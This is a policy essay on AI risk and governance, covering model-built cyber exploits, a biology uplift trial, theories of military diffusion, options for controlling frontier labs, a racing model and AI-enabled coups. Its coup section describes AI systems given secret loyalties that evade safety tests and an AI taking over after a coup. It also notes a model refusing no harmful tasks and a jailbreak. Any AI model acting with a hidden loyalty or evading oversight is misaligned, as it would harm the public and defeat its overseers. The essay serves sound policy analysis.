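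Low cost is the strongest reason to expect more attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of a widely used web browser for about $1,000 each. The browser's maker had published fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so success there overstates what a model could do against a well-protected company.

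Lambert (2026) takes a more relaxed view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He expected more attacks, with existing trouble arriving faster, but not a disaster. An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach a victim and get something valuable out. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he mostly stood by his argument but said he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

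A stronger objection to restricted release is that it achieves too little. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) agreed with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking models to well-meaning users. If open-weight models catch up within months, withholding one company's model cannot prevent the spread. But organisations could still prevent a lot of damage by using those months to repair their most exposed systems, which depends more on maintenance staff than on the laboratory.

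Attacks may not stay familiar for long. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by about the middle of 2027.

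### Biology

There is less evidence on biological weapons, and for novices it is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

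The AI group did not do statistically significantly better. About 5% of its members completed the core set, compared with about 7% of the other group. Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, as well as knowledge of what to do. A chatbot cannot do the hands-on part for a beginner, whereas a hacking agent can carry out much of an attack itself.

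Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks, and a later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026, and the participants were not trained biologists, who might be better at using the advice.

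Open-weight models are not far behind on biology either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models. The model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. These tests measure what a model knows or will discuss, but only trials like that of Hong and colleagues can establish whether its answers help someone in a laboratory.

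### Cost and organisational change

A state or armed group can acquire a technology without being able to fight with it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends largely on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it well. Technologies with a civilian market tend to get cheaper faster. Old institutions with settled careers and habits find it harder to change than those that experiment.

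| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low cost | Spreads quickly to almost anyone | Spreads mainly to new or flexible groups |
| High cost | Spreads to states that can afford it | Remains with very few states for a long time |

Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's example of a technology that is expensive and requires a lot of organizational change. A navy needs the ships, pilots, deck crews and admirals willing to stop building the fleet around battleships, so few navies have run carriers well. Suicide bombing costs little but disrupts how a group operates. Newer groups adopted it, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

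Drones fit the theory fairly well if cheap and expensive ones are treated separately. Large American armed drones cost tens of millions of dollars each and need trained crews and satellite links, and for years only a few states flew them. Small drones came from the civilian market for cameras and toys. By 2016 Islamic State, which had no air force or arms industry, was using them as weapons in Iraq.

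Organisation has also mattered among those who could afford drones. Ukraine built a large network of workshops and pilots and in 2024 created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Russia formed its own the next year. The American start-ups whose drones failed in Ukraine had money and good engineers, but they still failed because a useful drone force has to keep changing its equipment and tactics.

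The theory understates the importance of sellers. Horowitz himself later found, with Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, that armed drones spread faster after China began exporting them around 2011, especially to countries that were not democracies. A willing supplier had appeared, while buyers' budgets and habits had not suddenly changed. The spread of AI could similarly depend on whether a laboratory publishes its models' weights or a government stops it from doing so.

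Frontier models do not fit into any single place in the table. They are expensive to train but cheap to use, and investors and civilian customers have already paid for their development. How much an organisation must change to use them depends on the task. A criminal group can add an AI agent to its hacking with almost no reorganisation, so the theory predicts the fast, wide spread that British officials began to see in the autumn.

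Using a model to command forces is much harder, as the Pentagon's years of work on Maven showed. The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology.

So far, this test of the theory is encouraging but easy to pass. Organisational change is hard to measure in advance, and anyone who already knows which uses spread quickly can say those uses required little of it. A better test would be to predict which armed forces will adopt AI agents first, then check. Horowitz's theory would predict that young forces that experiment a lot will adopt them before older forces with larger budgets.

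Frontier models also change much faster than aircraft carriers did. An army could spend three years reorganising around one kind of AI agent, then find that a newer kind needs a different arrangement or hardly any reorganisation. That would weaken the early adopter's advantage. A rival army that still needs years to reorganise loses little by using a seven-month-old model, but a company facing a hacker may lose a great deal if its tools are that far behind.

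## Arguments for private, state and shared control

Some heads of frontier laboratories doubt that companies should be building the most advanced AI. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei would rather have companies and the government share control than give it all to the government. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement, Sam Altman wrote that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AGI) "were a government project", according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*.

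Most proposals recommend one of four arrangements: private laboratories competing under regulation, a single project led by one government, a partnership between companies and several allied states, or public expertise and equipment alongside commercial suppliers. Five questions help to compare them: whether the public can hold the people in charge to account, whether those people can protect their models from theft, how much pressure they are under to race, how easily a small group could use the AI to seize power, and whether the arrangement can keep up technically.

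### Competing laboratories under regulation

Nobody knows in advance which designs, products or safety methods will turn out best. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, that letting many firms compete shows which work best, while a government that part-owns AI companies has to choose which firms and methods to support. He also rejects "soft" nationalisation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

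Competition can also help safety. The research group Forethought studies the effects of advanced AI, and its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. For example, Amazon, which trains its own models, found the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. Segal also gives a diplomatic reason for restraint, expecting foreign partners to lose trust in American AI if Washington politicises its dealings with the companies.

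In the Open Forum article, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute objects that companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions this large. They answer to their customers and investors rather than to the whole population, as a democratic state does. Wroe also worries that AI will soon help build its successor, so a company with a small lead could quickly get too far ahead for anyone to catch.

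Defenders of private laboratories can reply that regulation makes a company answer to the public without the state owning it, and that a government running the only laboratory would inspect its own work. This reply depends on regulation that mostly doesn't exist yet in the United States. Amodei seems to accept this. He says "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and he has asked competitors to let outside evaluators test their models. Thierer's general rules would leave the companies freer to race.

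### One government-led project

Supporters of a government project usually argue that companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. They think that whoever controls it would have an overwhelming strategic advantage, and that companies cannot protect it from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

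Security is the best-supported premise in the case for a single, centralized AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government could give that help to several laboratories, or require them to meet its security standards. A single project would leave fewer systems to secure, but foreign spies would also try harder to break into it.

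Merging the laboratories would give the project a one-time head start. At the end of 2025 the five leading American laboratories together used three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, that much extra compute would amount to a lead of roughly eight to fourteen months. Bureaucracy or the departure of researchers could erase that lead.

Forethought argues that a bigger lead over China could reduce racing, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But China might merge its own laboratories in response. A project that politicians had presented to voters as a race against China would also be hard to pause.

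The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Officials kept part of the original Manhattan Project's money in an account hidden from the vice president, the cabinet and Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a modern version, though she takes no position on whether to have one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Independent auditors would check the project's handling of risk, and staff could raise concerns through a protected channel. Researchers at Forethought doubt that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful. They tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good, but they are much surer that nobody should be confident either way.

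Other supporters of public ownership want a civilian project. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them, and running their data centres like water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee the research, and the public could insist on open models without paid promotion. Researchers would be paid on civil-service scales, which would make it hard for the national laboratories to keep up with any private laboratory that survived. Anthropic's successful listing three months after the paper appeared made it look less likely that investors would abandon the companies.

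In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a market failure. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. Some readers of Schneier and Sanders replied that they trusted the current administration no more than the companies. Public ownership gives power to the government that carries out the takeover and also to whoever wins the next election.

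### A partnership of allied states

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading Western AI companies build frontier models together. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter program is a closer comparison, because CERN's research has little military use and can safely be shared among rival states. The F-35's partner countries pay part of the cost and get some of the work and technology, while the United States stays in charge.

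His argument has three premises. Training runs will become too expensive for almost any company. Allies own things the United States needs, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips. And it would be hard to plan a surprise attack or a secret abuse in a project with many partners, because too many people would have to go along with it.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding hostile rivalry. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

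The cost premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, and Anthropic has since trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Research and customer service still require enormous sums, but private investors have so far provided them.

How much say the allies would have is a harder problem. Belfield expects Washington to consult them but make the final decisions, with the machines kept in the United States and guarded by American security agencies. The allies' main protection would be the threat to leave and take their chips, energy and researchers elsewhere. That threat is not very convincing from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which rely on American military support.

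A voting system could give the partners more control. Researchers at Forethought have studied Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the United States and ten other countries set up in 1964. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes but needed partners with another 12.5% for important decisions, so it could block any decision but not make important ones alone. The same rule in an AI project would give allies a real check on the United States, though the US government has less reason to accept such a rule now than it had for a system that carried telephone and television signals.

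### Public capacity beside commercial suppliers

Toh and Mullins, whose work on military dependence covers much more than AI, want the government to recover skills it has given up. During the Second World War, officials set prices and wages and decided which factories got scarce materials. Later governments expected outsourcing to make weapons cheaper through competition. Toh and Mullins argue that outsourcing largely failed, because the defence industry shrank to a few dominant firms after the Cold War and costs did not fall.

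Under one proposal, the government would develop and maintain key parts of its own AI infrastructure, especially the systems that collect and organise battlefield data, and would keep buying commercial models where that saved money. The premises are that a government cannot properly inspect a system it rents whole, and that having several sellers does not help a buyer who cannot judge their products. Maven's history supports the emphasis on data.

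Officials don't need to train the best model to test other people's models, keep control of their own data or change suppliers without rebuilding everything. This answers the objection that the government cannot hire people good enough to keep up. Frontier laboratories do pay far more, and a public model would probably be out of date by the time it was ready. Toh and Mullins accept that building public capacity will be inefficient and expensive at first. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none of these laboratories competes at the frontier.

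Public expertise would make regulation work better, but officials would still need legal power to stop a company from training a dangerous system.

### The racing model

A small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has shaped much of the debate about whether fewer developers would be safer. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety.

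The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The teams do not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. The cost is the extra risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The benefit and cost balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses:

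*s* = μ / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams or enmity lowers safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1. The percentages illustrate the model and do not estimate any real risk.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
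| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capability, because they can then judge when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can relax if it is far ahead but cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind.

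Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. When capability matters a great deal (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. With everyone's capability public and μ = 2, five teams with an enmity of one half have a 45% chance of disaster, barely higher than the chance for two teams with full enmity. Merging the American laboratories might therefore achieve little if it turned a commercial contest into a more hostile one between two governments.

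Several of the model's assumptions fit today's laboratories badly. The model has one finish line, but laboratories release new AI systems every few months and several share the frontier. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but a real developer in fifth place could cause one too. The model also lets a team choose complete safety, which no laboratory knows how to achieve. A team with no rivals would always choose it, so the model assumes that all the danger comes from racing and cannot show that a government monopoly would be safe.

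Readers on LessWrong raised two more objections in *AI arms race*. The first is that precautions may not always slow a team down, because an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all, and customers dislike unreliable products. The second is that the model has no regulator. If a regulator could enforce a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10%, however many teams took part.

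The table's bottom row is probably closest to the laboratories' situation, because they publish test scores and can study each other's products, although they keep their newest models hidden. This is not reason enough for them all to stop publishing, because a regulator needs the same information to enforce a minimum level of safety, and secrecy would make it harder for rivals to trust each other and become less hostile.

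### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and they often fail when those people withhold it. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the legislature, but many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

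Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let people seize power with less cooperation from others. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give military AI systems a secret loyalty that safety tests miss, so that they act for someone else after the army has accepted them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than any other at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to build up power before acting openly.

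Company executives are best placed to build a hidden loyalty into an AI model, because they control its training. They can also use a new model privately before anyone outside has seen it. Voters cannot remove them, and at companies where founders hold shares with extra voting power, ordinary shareholders cannot either. Their staff are one remaining check, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, but that check will weaken as AI does more of the research. But a company has no army, so its leaders would probably need the state to put their AI into weapons and government offices first.

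A president already commands the army, the police and the intelligence agencies. When an unlawful order fails, it is usually because enough people refuse to carry it out, and AI could replace many of those people. State ownership would also remove a separate company that can refuse a contract, sue the government and explain its reasons in public. Anthropic did all three in 2026. If the head of a government laboratory refused the same request, the president could appoint someone else. With no rival laboratories, fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in an AI system.

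An allied project would preserve foreign governments' ability to act as a check, but only if they had access to the models and votes on how to use them. Developing public AI capacity alongside commercial suppliers would add independent experts who could inspect both the companies' models and the government's systems. A president could still dismiss those experts unless Congress protected them.

This is a forecast about AI more capable than today's. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, and nobody has shown that a model can keep a complex loyalty hidden through years of testing and use. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote the Forethought note that warns against centralisation, so the two works are not independent evidence. Still, the harm could be permanent, which justifies modest precautions before anyone knows how likely it is.

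The paper recommends training AI to refuse to help with a coup, auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the best models with several institutions and buying critical systems from independent suppliers. Of these, trained refusals conflict most with the Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses. Congress could itself write a short list of acts for models to refuse, such as using force against the legislature or ignoring a court order.

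A person who used AI to stage a coup might not keep power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the coup leader would have to trust the AI while removing the humans who could restrain it. If the AI had goals its developers never intended, the coup would have made it much easier for the AI to take over instead.

### The five tests

The table gives a judgement of each arrangement in the form its supporters could realistically hope for.

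| Test | Regulated private laboratories | One government project | Allied partnership | Public capacity beside suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability to the public | Moderate if the regulator is strong, otherwise poor | Good on paper, poor if the work is secret | Moderate, with responsibility split between governments | Good for the state's own AI, little effect on other uses |
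| Security against theft | Weak unless the state helps | Probably strongest, but the biggest target | Strong, with more people to vet | Little change for the laboratories, better for state data |
| Pressure to race | High without binding rules | Low at home, possibly higher with China | Low among partners, uncertain with China | Little change |
| Risk of seizure of power | Moderate, with several centres of power | Highest | Lower if partners have real votes | Slightly lower than with private laboratories alone |
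| Ability to keep pace | Strongest record | Uncertain | Uncertain, with slow decisions | Strong while suppliers cooperate |

People who expect superintelligence within a few years and think spies are about to steal it have the strongest reason to favour a government project, while those who worry more about a permanent seizure of power have reason to prefer several laboratories. The table does not show which danger is greater. Forethought expects the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

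The arrangements can also be combined. Forethought suggests a central body that does only pre-training and safety tests, then passes models to competing companies to refine and sell. Expanding public testing and expertise is the easiest step to defend now, because every arrangement needs officials who understand the models and because this step does not commit the country to a monopoly that would be hard to undo.

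### Whether many owners disperse power

Laboratories with different owners can make different decisions about what to train and what to refuse, but their independence is limited if they all need the same suppliers. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Google and Amazon design their own chips but, like Nvidia, rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

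Buying models from several laboratories protects an army less if the laboratories all rely on the same cloud. Suppose an army buys from four laboratories, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming unavailable in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the army would lose all four in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If all four ran on a single cloud with a one-in-ten chance of shutting down in any year, it would lose them all about once a decade. Adding a fifth laboratory on the same cloud would hardly reduce that risk.

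Having more investors does little to spread control, because many of them have no votes and all the leading American laboratories are subject to the same government, whoever owns them.

Competition between laboratories can give the government more bargaining power, as it did when other laboratories took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon. A single private laboratory would have been harder to replace, so it could more easily have refused the government's demands, but it would also have had far more power over everyone else. Having several laboratories protects the public from any one company better than it protects the companies or the public from the state.

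The same concentration makes regulation possible, since officials can watch a handful of chipmakers and data-centre owners more easily than thousands of software developers. Belfield describes multiparty control, in which the chips for a frontier training run would start only after several parties had approved the work cryptographically. A government holding the only key could shut down the whole industry. If a regulator, a court and an allied state each held a key, a training run would need approval from all three, so any of them could block it.
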